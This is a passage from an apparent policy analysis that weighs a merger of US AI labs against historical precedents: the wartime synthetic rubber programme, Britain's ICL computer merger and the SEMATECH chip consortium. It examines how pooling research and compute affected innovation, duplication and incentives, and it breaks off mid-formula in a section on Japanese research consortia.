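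If progress depends on replacing the current recipe, five labs that all use it may count as only one or two approaches in the table above, and a merger would lose little. If progress depends on many smaller choices, such as which skills to train first, the labs probably count as four or five, and a merger would risk more. Most progress since 2020 has come from improving the recipe, which favours critics of a merger, but nobody has measured how independent the labs' choices are.

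### More compute for bets, and who chooses them

Supporters of a merger reply that a larger pool of compute would allow more approaches to be tested at once. Pooling resources did help the Manhattan Project in this way, because Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago, the universities that developed the main methods, could never have built the plants themselves. For AI labs, the benefit depends on how much compute each test needs. If a serious test of a new approach needs 500,000 H100-equivalents, the five labs could run ten tests at once between them with the chips they had at the end of 2025, and a merged project could run 12. If it needs 1.5 million, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could run one each, and the merged project could run four. If it needs 2 million, no single lab could run any, and the merged project could run three. Pooling therefore makes much difference only for tests that would take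 up most of a lab's chips, and labs usually test ideas on a much smaller scale first.

Critics reply that a merged lab might have the resources to try an idea and still not approve it. Suppose each lab head has a 20% chance of backing a particular unfashionable idea. If five heads decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, compared with 20% for a single director. Extra layers of approval lower the chance further, since an idea that needs two independent approvals at 20% each has a 4% chance. The advantage of having five labs shrinks if their heads think alike, and the similarity of their current methods suggests that they often do.

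The Manhattan Project partly solved this problem by leaving the competing methods with separate teams, each under a scientist who believed in its work. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, for example, kept pressing Groves to expand the electromagnetic plant. A merged AI project could similarly give each former lab its own budget and let it choose its own research. That would preserve much of the variety, but also much of the duplication that the merger was supposed to end.

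## Research shared by rivals under state direction: the US synthetic rubber programme

A government can also leave rival companies separate and make them share what they learn. The United States did this with synthetic rubber during the Second World War. Output rose from almost nothing to more than 700,000 tons a year, but the shared research programme that continued after the war discovered little.

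### The shortage and the agreement

Before the war, more than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, and a single tank needed a ton of it, according to American Affairs. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the American supply (Field 2023, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*). The United States had produced barely 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber of all types in 1941, most of it unsuitable for tyres (ICIS 2008, *History of the synthetic rubber industry*).

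The best available substitute for natural rubber was a German invention, which the Americans called GR-S. Chemists make it by linking small molecules of butadiene and styrene into long chains. Standard Oil of New Jersey had obtained the American patents through a partnership with the German chemical company IG Farben, but the tyre makers knew more about making tyres from rubber.

On December 19, 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tyre makers (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and United States Rubber) agreed to share patents and technical information. *Time* credited the agreement to "nudges" from the Justice Department. Other agreements covering the ingredients soon followed. According to Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for the US Senate, the government paid for the plants and owned them through an agency called the Rubber Reserve Company.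 Private companies ran the plants, and the government covered their costs plus a fixed fee.

| Product | What the companies shared | What they earned |
|---|---|---|
| GR-S, for tyres | Patents, free of charge, and data through a joint committee | Operating fee |
| Butadiene and styrene, the ingredients of GR-S | Patents, and data on request | Operating fee, plus one-eighth of a cent a pound to divide among patent owners |
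| Butyl, for inner tubes | Standard licensed its patents to the government | Operating fee, plus royalties for Standard after the war |

In Solo's judgement, the GR-S committee worked well enough among its five members, but the system for sharing data on the ingredients did not. All requests went through one technical adviser, who had two other jobs. A company had to justify each request, and it couldn't ask for a rival's data unless it already knew the data existed.

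Until March 1946, the GR-S partners put everything they invented in the field into the pool. For the next three years, they could charge newcomers a royalty for inventions they had paid for themselves. From 1949, new research contracts gave the government any discovery the plant operators made about general-purpose rubber, whoever had paid for the work.

### How output grew so fast

The figures for 1942 to 1945 come from PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, and the 1941 figure comes from American Affairs. The 1941 figure probably covers only general-purpose rubber, which would explain why it is so far below ICIS's total.

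| Year | GR-S output (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 230 |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

In 1942 the companies settled on one recipe of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene, mixed in soapy water at 50°C. NIST's *World War II* explains that the plants had to meet uniform specifications, so a tyre factory could use rubber from any of them. The common recipe also made it easy for plants to learn from one another. If ten plants run the same process and each solves a different fault, sharing gives every plant ten solutions instead of one. The patent agreements also let a new operator start work without negotiating a licence with each owner.

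American Affairs calls the programme one of the most successful industrial policies in American history. Solo is much less impressed, because the programme missed its targets in the year planners expected to be critical. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt had appointed to rescue the programme, called for 450,000 tons of GR-S in 1943, but the plants made about 40% of that. The shortfall did little harm, mainly because the Allies put off invading France until 1944.

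Some parts of the programme did far better than others. Companies could make butadiene from alcohol or from petroleum. The alcohol process was simple and had already worked abroad. Its plants supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943 and eventually ran at up to 213% of their rated capacity. The petroleum processes were newer and more complicated, and most started late. Butyl, which Standard's chemists had discovered only in 1937, did worst. The committee wanted 60,000 tons in 1943 and got 1,373, and Standard had to redesign the process before it worked properly.

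The petroleum plants were delayed partly because their processes were new and partly because they competed with aviation fuel production for equipment and raw materials. But the same government, using the same kind of contract, expanded the proven process much faster than the new ones.

The programme nearly left out its most useful process, which made rubber from alcohol. Its planners relied mostly on advice from the oil and tyre companies, and added alcohol in May 1942 only after a Senate committee pressed for it. Jesse Jones, the official in charge, told the Rubber Survey Committee, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." The programme also turned down a Soviet offer to exchange technical information, although the Soviet Union had the world's largest synthetic rubber industry in 1940. The companies shared what they knew with each other, but nobody in the agency could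 judge what they had left out.

### What the research programme found

GR-S overheated in heavy truck and aircraft tyres, which still needed natural rubber. So the government kept paying for research after the war, to find a full substitute and to make synthetic rubber cheaper and better. By June 1952 it had spent $40.9 million. Companies received $24.4 million of this and universities $12.9 million, but $7.6 million of the universities' share paid for a testing laboratory at Akron. That left about $5.3 million, or 13% of the total, for other university research.

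Solo traced the main advances of the period to their origins. Polymer, which appears several times in the table, was a company that the Canadian government owned but ran for profit.

| Advance | Benefit | Who developed it | Part played by the US programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold rubber | Longer-lasting tyre treads | Phillips Petroleum, from German research | Developed it further from 1949 |
| Oil-extended rubber | Raw materials perhaps 20% cheaper | General Tire, with Polymer | Paid another company for a rival version |
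| Carbon black mixed in before the rubber sets | Cheaper, cleaner manufacture | General Tire | None |
| Tougher carbon blacks | Longer-lasting treads | Phillips Petroleum | None |
| New butadiene catalyst | Reportedly 20% more butadiene from the same petroleum | Dow Chemical and Polymer | None |
| Cold-resistant butyl | Inner tubes that didn't crack in winter | Polymer, though Standard also claimed it | None |
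| Synthetic natural rubber | A substitute for imports in heavy tyres | Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone, separately | Paid the three for other research |

Phillips, General Tire, Dow and Polymer were the only substantial companies in the industry without government research contracts when they did their critical work. Phillips and General Tire later accepted them, and Solo found no further important advances from either company. This is weak evidence on its own, because the government sold the plants only a few years later.

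Cold rubber is the clearest example of what went wrong. It uses nearly the same ingredients as GR-S, but the chains form at about 5°C, which makes the rubber tougher. Goodrich had nine patents on the process before the war and put them all in the pool. Waiting made sense during the war because refrigeration equipment was scarce and tyre makers did not want to change their methods again. Goodrich still did nothing after the war, and its research managers told Solo that they could not have used an improvement in GR-S to their own advantage. Phillips, which hoped to enter the business, read reports of German work on cold rubber and built a pilot plant. The programme took up the process only after Phillips had shown that it worked.

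Goodrich also passed over oil-extended rubber. Manufacturers were softening GR-S with a chemical that shortened its chains, which also weakened it. Emmet Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, proposed keeping the chains long and softening the rubber with cheap oil. He took the idea to General Tire instead. General Tire ran a plant for the government and would have had to reveal anything it tried there, so it developed the process in Canada.

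The three companies that made synthetic natural rubber announced it in 1955, about six months after the sale of the plants. The programme had spent years looking for a way to make it. The government then sued Goodrich, arguing that the company's research contract covered the discovery.

*The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (Morris, 2017) agrees with Solo that the research effort ultimately failed, and concludes that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation.

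### Sharing, fixed fees and incentives

The butadiene agreement penalised a company for adopting a better method. For example, the operator of a plant making 100 million pounds a year would earn $125,000 from the royalty of one-eighth of a cent a pound. If the operator switched to a rival's process that saved one cent a pound, the government would save $1 million. The operator would save nothing, because the government already covered its costs, and might have to pay the rival the whole $125,000.

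Sharing kept a company from getting ahead of its rivals by inventing something, and the fixed fee kept it from profiting by cutting costs. Butyl helps to separate the effects of these two rules. Standard kept control of its butyl patents, so sharing took little away from it, but its fees and royalties were fixed and it did little to improve the product. Polymer had to exchange butyl patents and information with Standard, yet it solved the cracking problem because it was losing sales in the Canadian winter. In this case, at least, the lack of commercial pressure did more harm than the duty to share. Polymer's record also suggests that government ownership was not the main problem.

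Sharing seems to have mattered more for GR-S. A better tyre rubber would have helped Goodrich sell tyres, but its competitors would have had the same rubber. But Goodrich's managers had an interest in blaming the contract for their own lack of enthusiasm, which is a reason for some caution about their explanation.

The expected sale of the plants gave companies another reason to withhold findings. A company that found an improvement in the early 1950s could share it immediately, or wait and use it against competitors after the sale. Temporarily pooling AI labs' research would create the same temptation.

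Reduced effort could cancel the gain from sharing research. Under the earlier formula for know-how spreading between labs, four labs that already benefit from half of each other's research would progress 26% faster with complete sharing, provided they all work as hard as before. The gain disappears if they each cut their research by 37.5%, because together they then do only as much as 2.5 labs did before, which is what each lab could already draw on. If three-quarters of the research already spreads, a 19% cut is enough to cancel the gain.

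A full merger would partly solve this problem, because the merged labs would no longer have domestic rivals to hide discoveries from. But it would also remove the competition that made Phillips and General Tire look for improvements.

### The case for the programme's science

Solo counted commercial products, which is a harsh test for university research. Peter Debye at Cornell worked out how to measure the size of long molecules from how they scatter light, and William Harkins at Chicago explained where the chains grow in the soapy mixture. Both had the programme's support, and chemists everywhere could use the results. The Library of Congress' *The Synthetic Rubber Project* describes a collection of 8,000 technical reports from the programme. Solo complained that much of this work sat unread because nobody had the job of turning it into better rubber.

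Officials also claimed cold rubber and oil-extended rubber as successes of the programme. The claim is partly fair for cold rubber, which the programme tested and developed after Phillips' pilot work. It is weaker for oil-extended rubber. In a patent dispute, the government argued that General Tire's process was not original because chemists already knew that oil softened rubber. But if the idea was already known, the programme could have developed it years earlier. The dispute comes up in an interview with Greer, the programme's former head of research, at the Science History Institute.

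The programme's failure to make synthetic natural rubber is easier to excuse, because private laboratories had not solved the problem before 1953 either. That year the German chemist Karl Ziegler discovered catalysts that gave chemists much better control over how molecules join, and Goodrich used one to make its version.

### Which kind of problem AI is

The rubber programme was good at expanding a process that already worked. Participants knew what to make and needed to make more of it, so they could copy plants, share solutions and measure success in tons. The programme was much worse at finding new processes, because that required someone to persist with an unproven idea despite having little to gain.

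Parts of frontier AI development look like the first kind of work, such as building data centres, running existing models for more customers and scaling up training methods that labs know will work. A merged project could also give every former lab the best lab's methods, as the GR-S agreement gave every plant the same recipe, though the leading lab would gain least.

But building a second plant doubled the supply of rubber, while running a second copy of a model does not make it more capable. Frontier progress requires better models, and OpenAI's stall in pretraining suggests that more chips alone do not produce them. In this respect, AI in 2026 is more like the search for a new rubber than the expansion of rubber production.

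Most of that search is for improvements to a recipe all the labs share, so cold rubber is a better comparison than synthetic natural rubber. Morris thinks government programmes are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones, which would be encouraging for a merged AI project, but Solo found that even the improvements came from outside the programme. Solo's case histories are more specific, and they suggest that a pooled project would quickly spread a proven improvement but be slower to find one.

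A merged AI project could avoid some of the rubber programme's mistakes. It would employ researchers who could judge each other's work, and it could test many ideas within days and reward the teams behind the best ones. AI agents also don't need a share of the profits to work on an unpromising idea. But people would still decide which ideas the agents worked on, and Goodrich's managers had turned down both cold rubber and Pfau's oil even though they had enough chemists.

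## A state-backed merger of computer makers: Britain's ICL

The rubber companies could copy each other's improvements because they all followed one recipe, but copying is much harder when companies' products work differently, even after a merger. In 1968, the British government brought together the country's two main computer makers, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric Computers, to form International Computers Limited (ICL). Neither company's computers could run programs written for the other's. ICL took more than six years to deliver a replacement for both product lines, and in 1981 the government had to rescue the company.

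### Why the government wanted a merger

Tony Benn, the minister of technology, argued for the merger in Parliament in June 1968, saying that Britain should not depend wholly on foreign computer makers and that scale mattered most in the industry (Hansard, 1968). American companies could spread their research costs over a huge home market, backed by defence and space spending. Benn said a merger would end duplication in research, sales and service, and create the largest specialist in commercial and scientific computers outside the United States.

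The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, in the *ICL Technical Journal* (1988), estimates that ICT spent about £20 million ($56 million) over four years developing its main range, the 1900 series. IBM spent about $500 million on its rival System/360. The comparison makes ICT look more efficient than it was, because IBM designed its own disc drives and most of its electronic components, while ICT bought them from others.

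In the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005), the former ICL executive Peter Hall recalls that both companies refused to merge when Benn's predecessor suggested it. Benn then offered ICT a loan guarantee and support for a large new computer if the two merged, and said that otherwise he would have nothing more to do with the industry. *A Brief History of ICL* quotes ICL's first managing director, Arthur Humphreys, as saying that Benn called this method "a golden rod", though Humphreys remembered some pain from the rod and very little gold.

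The government promised up to £13.5 million for research over four years, on condition that ICL increased its own research spending. It also bought 10.5% of the shares for £3.5 million, but paid only a tenth of that up front. Plessey, a maker of telephone equipment, put in £18 million. Campbell-Kelly, whom Hall quotes, thought the government had achieved a great deal of rationalisation for very little money, but had left ICL "financially hobbled from the day it began operations".

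The Conservative MP David Price supported the merger in principle but doubted that Britain, with about 1,400 of the Western world's 50,000 computers, was a big enough market. He wanted ICL to find a European partner. He also expected trouble in joining two research teams with experience of different systems.

### Two ranges that could not share programs

A finished program is a list of numeric instructions for one design of processor. ICT's 1900 series and English Electric's System 4 used different instructions, so a payroll program written for one would not run on the other. They also stored text differently, with six bits (binary digits) per character on the 1900 and eight on System 4. A 12-letter name took up 72 bits on one and 96 on the other, so customers switching between them would have had to convert their files as well as their programs.

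Each company had chosen its design for good reasons. ICT's six-bit characters needed a quarter less memory than eight-bit ones, and memory made up about a quarter of a processor's cost, so ICT saved about 6% of that cost. ICT also started from a Canadian computer that already worked, which let it deliver its first 1900 more than a year before IBM delivered a System/360 in Britain. English Electric based System 4 on an American design that followed IBM's instruction set, which saved it much of the cost of writing software.

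ICL also inherited a third range, the 4100, from a company that English Electric had absorbed in 1967. J. K. Buckle, who helped design their replacement, wrote in the *ICL Technical Journal* (1978) that the three ranges were "incompatible in almost every respect".

Customers had large collections of programs for their machines, and if they had to rewrite everything to move to a different ICL range, they could just as easily move to IBM. Benn therefore insisted that ICL keep making and servicing both main ranges. He told Parliament that the incompatibility between the ranges had deadlocked the merger until 1967, when a group of experts from the two companies concluded that they could design a new range to take over the work of both "without difficulty".

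### Keep one, keep both or start again

Dropping either range immediately would have broken Benn's promise and lost customers. Keeping both permanently would have meant developing each new processor and operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs) twice. Suppose two companies each spend £6 million a year on their current range and £4 million on the next one. While both current ranges remain on sale, a merger saves none of the £12 million spent on them. It can combine only the £8 million for future ranges, and the merged company must spend some of that helping both sets of customers move to the new range.

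ICL had several small teams work on rival designs. One extended the 1900 series, another continued System 4 and kept following IBM, and two developed in-house research projects. Smaller teams looked at outside ideas. A team of six worked on what ICL called the "synthetic option", a new design that could borrow from any of the others. The teams exchanged ideas freely, and in May 1969, after about five months, ICL chose the synthetic option.

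Buckle gives two main reasons for replacing the old ranges. Running three production lines was expensive, and all three designs dated from the early 1960s, so they would need major changes to use newer technology. But he says ICL had unannounced improvements that could have kept the 1900 and System 4 going for several more years. A new design probably had a political advantage, since neither company's engineers or customers had to accept the other's system.

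English Electric had faced this choice before. After merging with Leo Computers in 1963, it found both companies' machines too limited to extend and began designing a new range. Within a year, it gave up and turned to the American design that became System 4, but ICL found no similar shortcut.

| Step | Date | Time after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| ICL chooses the new design | May 1969 | 10 months |
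| It announces the two largest models of the 2900 series | October 1974 | 6 years 3 months |
| It delivers the first one | December 1974 | 6 years 5 months |
| It starts selling software that runs old programs | April 1977 | 8 years 9 months |
| It delivers the smaller 2950 | June 1978 | 9 years 11 months |

In a later article in the *ICL Technical Journal* (1989), Campbell-Kelly blames most of the development delays on the operating systems. Software accounted for £56 million, or 35%, of ICL's research and development spending over six years. ICL had to abandon GEORGE 3, its well-regarded operating system for the 1900, while American companies were selling systems they had been improving for seven or eight years. The replacement, VME/B, was slow and full of bugs, and ICL lost some orders because of it. Fixing it left fewer resources for a second operating system, VME/K, which gave less than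 half the performance of IBM's equivalent.

Chips also improved faster than ICL could finish its computers. In late 1975, the company replaced two planned processors with designs that used newer chips, which delayed the mid-sized models by about another two years.

### The cost of the old lines

There is no published total for what it cost ICL to keep the old ranges going, but the company was developing new machines for them as well as repairing existing ones. The Computer Conservation Society's *ICT/ICL 1900 Series* describes three later generations of 1900 hardware, which by 1973 had made the top of the range six times as powerful. That year ICL also launched a small computer based on the 1900 design, the 2903, and sold about 2,600 in five years. In 1976 it announced a 2900-series model and, two months later, another small computer of the old type. Customers were unsure whether ICL was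 introducing a new range from the top down or an old one from the bottom up, and Campbell-Kelly says it was doing both.

ICL was also still selling £70 million of new and rebuilt equipment a year from its old 1900 line in 1977, according to *ICL 1900*, a market report. It could not risk those sales by announcing a replacement before customers could use it, because they would wait for it instead of buying. ICT had made that mistake in 1964, when the successful launch of the 1900 made orders for its older models collapse and led to a financial crisis.

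An emulator makes a new computer imitate an old one, so customers can switch without rewriting their programs, though these usually run more slowly than software written for the new machine. ICL had an emulator for 1900 programs but kept it for internal use because it wanted to sell the 2900 on its technical merits. It began selling emulators for both old ranges only in 1977, under pressure from competitors, and they stopped some customers from leaving. Management therefore caused part of the delay customers experienced.

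The emulators raised the number of operating systems ICL supported on the new range from two to four. ICL had designed the 2900 series to eliminate incompatibilities between models, but by 1982 the market report *ICL 2900 Series* was describing the earlier models as increasingly expensive to support because of incompatibilities among them.

### IBM and the rescue of 1981

ICL grew during the 1970s but stayed far smaller than IBM. John Garrett, a Labour MP, gave the figures in a debate recorded in Hansard (1981). Between 1972 and 1979, ICL's annual turnover grew from £150 million to £624 million, and its profit from £3 million to £45 million. British prices rose about 2.6-fold over those years, so turnover grew by about 60% in real terms. IBM's turnover was still 15 times as large. By the late 1970s, ICL considered itself perhaps three years behind IBM in key processor technology.

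By 1981, ICL was spending about £60 million a year on research and development, and the government was paying about a tenth of that. Garrett said the company had spent a total of about £500 million on the 2900 series. Campbell-Kelly's figures imply that all of ICL's research and development cost only £160 million over the six years he covers, so Garrett's total must cover a longer period or include other costs.

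In 1979 IBM started cutting its prices steeply. A recession, high interest rates and a strong pound then pushed ICL into losses. In March 1981, the government agreed to guarantee up to £200 million of loans for two years, on top of £70 million from ICL's banks. ICL's new managing director, Robb Wilmot, cancelled its in-house chip development and turned to the Japanese company Fujitsu for chips. Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990 and fully absorbed it in 2002.

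### Did the merger help?

On one view, the merger preserved a British computer industry. At the time of the rescue, ICL had 35% of the British market and employed about 23,000 people in the country. Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, said that only IBM had a bigger customer base outside America and Japan. But government purchasing also helped ICL survive. The government bought its large computers from ICL without inviting other bids, provided that ICL's offer was competitive, and Hall thought this policy vital to the company.

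The opposing view is that the merger used up the years when the British companies could have caught up. ICL spent most of its technical effort on replacing systems that worked, while IBM kept improving a 1964 design that its customers already used. According to Hall, the computer scientist Stan Gill said in 1973 that the industry was very little better off than if Benn had left it alone.

On pace, the second view is more convincing, though it probably exaggerates what the separate companies could have achieved. ICT might have saved several years by updating the 1900 series, since it would have had no System 4 customers to support. But it had already needed a government loan in 1965 to keep developing the 1900, and it had only about 2% of the world market. More public money might not have closed the gap either. By Hall's figures, France spent £139 million on its computer industry in about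 ten years and Germany spent £365 million, far more than Britain. He saw no clear sign that they did better.

### What carries over to AI labs

ICL combined companies that trailed IBM and, even together, were a small fraction of its size. The five American AI labs together would have 3.5 times the compute of the largest among them. ICL's failure to overtake IBM is therefore weak evidence about what a pool of that size could do. Its experience is more useful as evidence on the difficulty of integrating merged companies.

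AI models from different labs, like ICL's two ranges, cannot simply be combined. The numbers inside GPT and Claude come from separate training runs on different designs, so averaging them would produce nonsense. A merged project would have much the same options as ICL: continue one lab's models, continue several, or train a new one in a common codebase. While it continued several, it would have to keep paying for separate training runs and support, so it would eliminate little duplicated work.

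The time lost could be serious. IBM replaced its processor technology about every four years in the early 1970s, so ICL took about 1.6 IBM generations to deliver its first new computer. Google took 11 months to get from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, and at that pace 1.6 generations would take about 18 months. Stopping progress for that long would lose the project far more than the six and a half months of progress it might gain from pooling chips. The actual loss would be smaller, because the project could keep improving its existing models in the meantime, as ICL did with the 1900.

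A merged AI project could also drop models more easily than ICL could drop a line of computers. Labs replace their models within months, while some ICL customers were still running programs written for the 1900 series in the 21st century. Most users give an AI model instructions in ordinary language, and can often give the same instructions to a different model. Some do become attached to one model, and complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users within days of withdrawing it in August 2025. But few customers would have to rewrite years of work if the project kept only the best lab's models.

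Where software does need rewriting, AI agents can now do much of the work. ICT spent all of 1965 recruiting 100 programmers, and shelved or delayed some of the software it had promised because it had too few. A merged project could assign thousands of agents to the rewriting as soon as it had chosen which system to keep.

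## A research consortium of rival chipmakers: SEMATECH

Companies can also pool part of their research without merging. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers and the US Defense Department formed SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve how its members made chips. The companies stayed rivals. Unlike the wartime rubber companies, they decided for themselves what to share, and any member could leave with two years' notice.

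### Why the chipmakers joined forces

The price of computer memory fell by 70% between 1984 and 1985, after chipmakers, especially in Japan, built too many factories. Most American companies then stopped making DRAMs, the standard memory chips. *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes a widespread belief that American companies had fallen behind in manufacturing. The Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers, though imports made up only 3% of the military chips it had surveyed.

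SEMATECH was modeled partly on Japan's VLSI project, which the Japanese government and five of the country's electronics companies funded from 1976 to 1980. (VLSI stands for "very large-scale integration", or putting a great many components on one chip.) About 100 researchers from the companies worked in a joint laboratory, mostly on equipment and materials that every chipmaker needed, while each company developed its own chips separately. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, people in both Japan and the United States thought the project had greatly improved the skills of Japan's chipmakers.

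SEMATECH had about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Members paid the rest, each contributing 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for between six months and two and a half years. SEMATECH's rules barred it from selling chips, so it could not compete with its members.

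### From production methods to suppliers

SEMATECH first planned to build an advanced chip factory, learn to run it well and teach its members how. It built the factory in 32 weeks and gave the members the engineering plans. But it soon turned to helping the companies that made chipmaking equipment. It spent less than $30 million of its budget on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million out of $233 million in 1991.

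The usual explanation is that members would not share their best production processes. A company that can make a chip more cheaply than its rivals loses that advantage if it teaches them how. IBM and AT&T did give SEMATECH two memory-chip processes to practise on, but both companies made chips mainly for their own equipment, so they had less to lose.

Webre gives other reasons for the change and mentions secrecy only as a general risk of consortia. The members' processes varied so much that many could not have used each other's. IBM was making chips with features 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) wide, while Rockwell's were 1.8 microns wide. SEMATECH's 0.8-micron methods would be out of date by the time the slower companies were ready for them. Robert Noyce, who ran the consortium, said that American equipment makers were much weaker than expected. The government also pressed for more contracts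 with outside companies.

On either explanation, equipment was easier to share. The members used largely the same machines, so a better machine helped them all without giving any member an advantage over the others. SEMATECH paid up to a third of the cost of developing a new machine, the supplier kept the technology, and members had the right to buy the machine first. Initially, suppliers had to wait a year before selling these machines to other chipmakers. SEMATECH dropped that rule in 1991 after strong criticism from outsiders and suppliers.

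Members could also share the cost of testing. If 14 companies each spend $2 million testing the same machine, they pay $28 million for results that a single $2 million test could provide. The National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* credits SEMATECH with common tests, standards and "roadmaps", which are agreed timetables for what each type of equipment will need to do. With a roadmap, a company that makes light-sensitive coatings can prepare for the next generation of machines before anyone has built them.

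Sharing costs did not save every supplier. GCA had once led the market for machines that print circuits onto silicon, but Nikon had overtaken it. SEMATECH paid GCA to improve its machines and arranged to buy 16 of them for members to try. GCA still got too few orders to survive, and its owner closed it in 1993.

The consortium may also have narrowed the industry's research. Small equipment makers told Webre that chipmakers had become less willing to fund projects outside SEMATECH. But SEMATECH also supported a second maker of circuit-printing machines, which took a different approach from GCA's.

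### What members did with their own research budgets

Irwin and Klenow used company accounts to test whether SEMATECH changed its members' research spending. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research and development, including dues to SEMATECH. Their sample had 689 yearly observations of 71 American semiconductor companies, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993.

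| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Non-members' spending rose much more, but partly because new, research-heavy companies had entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes. After these adjustments, membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

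They took 1.4 percentage points as a typical estimate of how much SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending as a share of sales. In 1991 the six members spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. By that estimate, the members would have spent 12% of sales, or $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH. The difference of about $300 million is 12% of what the members would have spent and about 9% of what all the firms in the sample would have spent.

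The accounts do not show what kind of research the members gave up. Suppose a company cuts its research spending by $10 million. If it dropped a test because SEMATECH had already done it, the company saved money and nobody lost any knowledge. If it dropped a search for a better process because it expected its rivals to get the same machines anyway, the industry may never find that process.

Irwin and Klenow thought duplication was the better explanation. If members had instead been learning less, their productivity should have suffered, but it is unclear whether it did. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of SEMATECH's effect on annual productivity growth ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, and none was distinguishable from zero. They also asked all 14 members directly, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said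 it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

Even if the $300 million was all duplicated work, the members' research overlapped only partly. The six companies paid at most $90 million in total dues, so they cut their in-house research by $300 million to $390 million. SEMATECH spent $233 million that year, so each dollar it spent replaced about $1.30 to $1.70 of their in-house research. If all six had been doing exactly the same work, each dollar would have replaced $6.

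Webre gives two reasons why avoiding duplication saves less than people expect. Companies often have to repeat research to understand it well enough to use, so they still need their own laboratories. And rivals that seem to be doing the same research are often taking different routes to similar products.

The estimate is also shaky. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with some of the original data, they found that the published table had swapped two sets of results. In one calculation that weighted small and large companies equally, the fall in research spending should have been 0.01 points, not 1.04. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and only 11 made a broad range of chips, as all six members did.

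Flamm and Wang then compared the members only with other companies that made or designed integrated circuits. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 2% of sales in the long run when they gave larger companies more weight, but they found no clear effect when they weighted all companies equally. Adding more companies and five more years of data made the estimates less precise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but that this doesn't show whether the consortium was worthwhile.

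They also point out that sharing can lead companies to do more research. Suppose two companies each need the same $60 million of preliminary work before they can start their own $30 million project, which would bring in $80 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and makes $20 million, so both go ahead.

### Whether SEMATECH paid off

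Members that measured their own benefits reported large ones. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Around 2006, SEMATECH claimed that members earned 540% a year on their investment (Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*). *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculated members' returns more carefully, using a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. It did not estimate the return to the country as a whole or the effect on members' own research.

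Reviews by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, were favourable but cautious. In July, *Federal Research* (1992) found SEMATECH on schedule to meet its main goal of making state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment by the end of the year. In September, GAO concluded that SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium can improve an industry's technology, but that it was uncertain whether other industries could repeat this. Executives had told GAO a year earlier that technology spread most easily through personal contact, and that lending staff to SEMATECH in Austin had been useful.

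Three members left, complaining that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced processes and was handing out cash to equipment makers. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departures in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. Some smaller chipmakers never joined. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor, for example, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

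The behaviour of the companies that stayed in SEMATECH is better evidence of its value than any of the estimated returns. After federal funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had before, which they would probably not have done if the subsidy had been the only attraction.

It is much less clear that SEMATECH saved the American chip industry. American companies regained the largest share of the world market in 1993, and one member told Irwin and Klenow that the consortium was "a key ingredient" in the recovery. But the industry's profits started to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH signed its first research contract with an outside company in the spring of 1989. The dollar had also fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition.

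Demand was also shifting from memory chips to microprocessors, where American companies were strong. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a critical article, argues that memory chips compete on cost, while logic chips such as microprocessors compete on what they can do. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing, not chip design, so it deserves little credit for the success of Intel's microprocessors.

### Which Japanese consortia worked

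SEMATECH is a single case, but Japan's government sponsored many consortia after the VLSI project. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) examines about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992. It compares the number of patents each participant had in the technologies its consortium worked on, before, during and after the project, with the number held by similar companies that did not take part.

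In the strictest comparison, joining a consortium raised a company's patenting by only about 5%. Patents are an imperfect measure, because many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research. Members therefore had a reason to hold back discoveries until the project ended, and their patenting did rise afterwards. In interviews, companies said they often ran their own research alongside the consortium's if the technology looked profitable.

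To find out which consortia worked best, Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar the members were in two ways. They measured technological similarity by comparing the members' patents. For two companies *i* and *j*, with patents in each field listed as *F*:

similarity = (F_i · F_j) ÷ √((F_i · F_i)(F_j · F_j))

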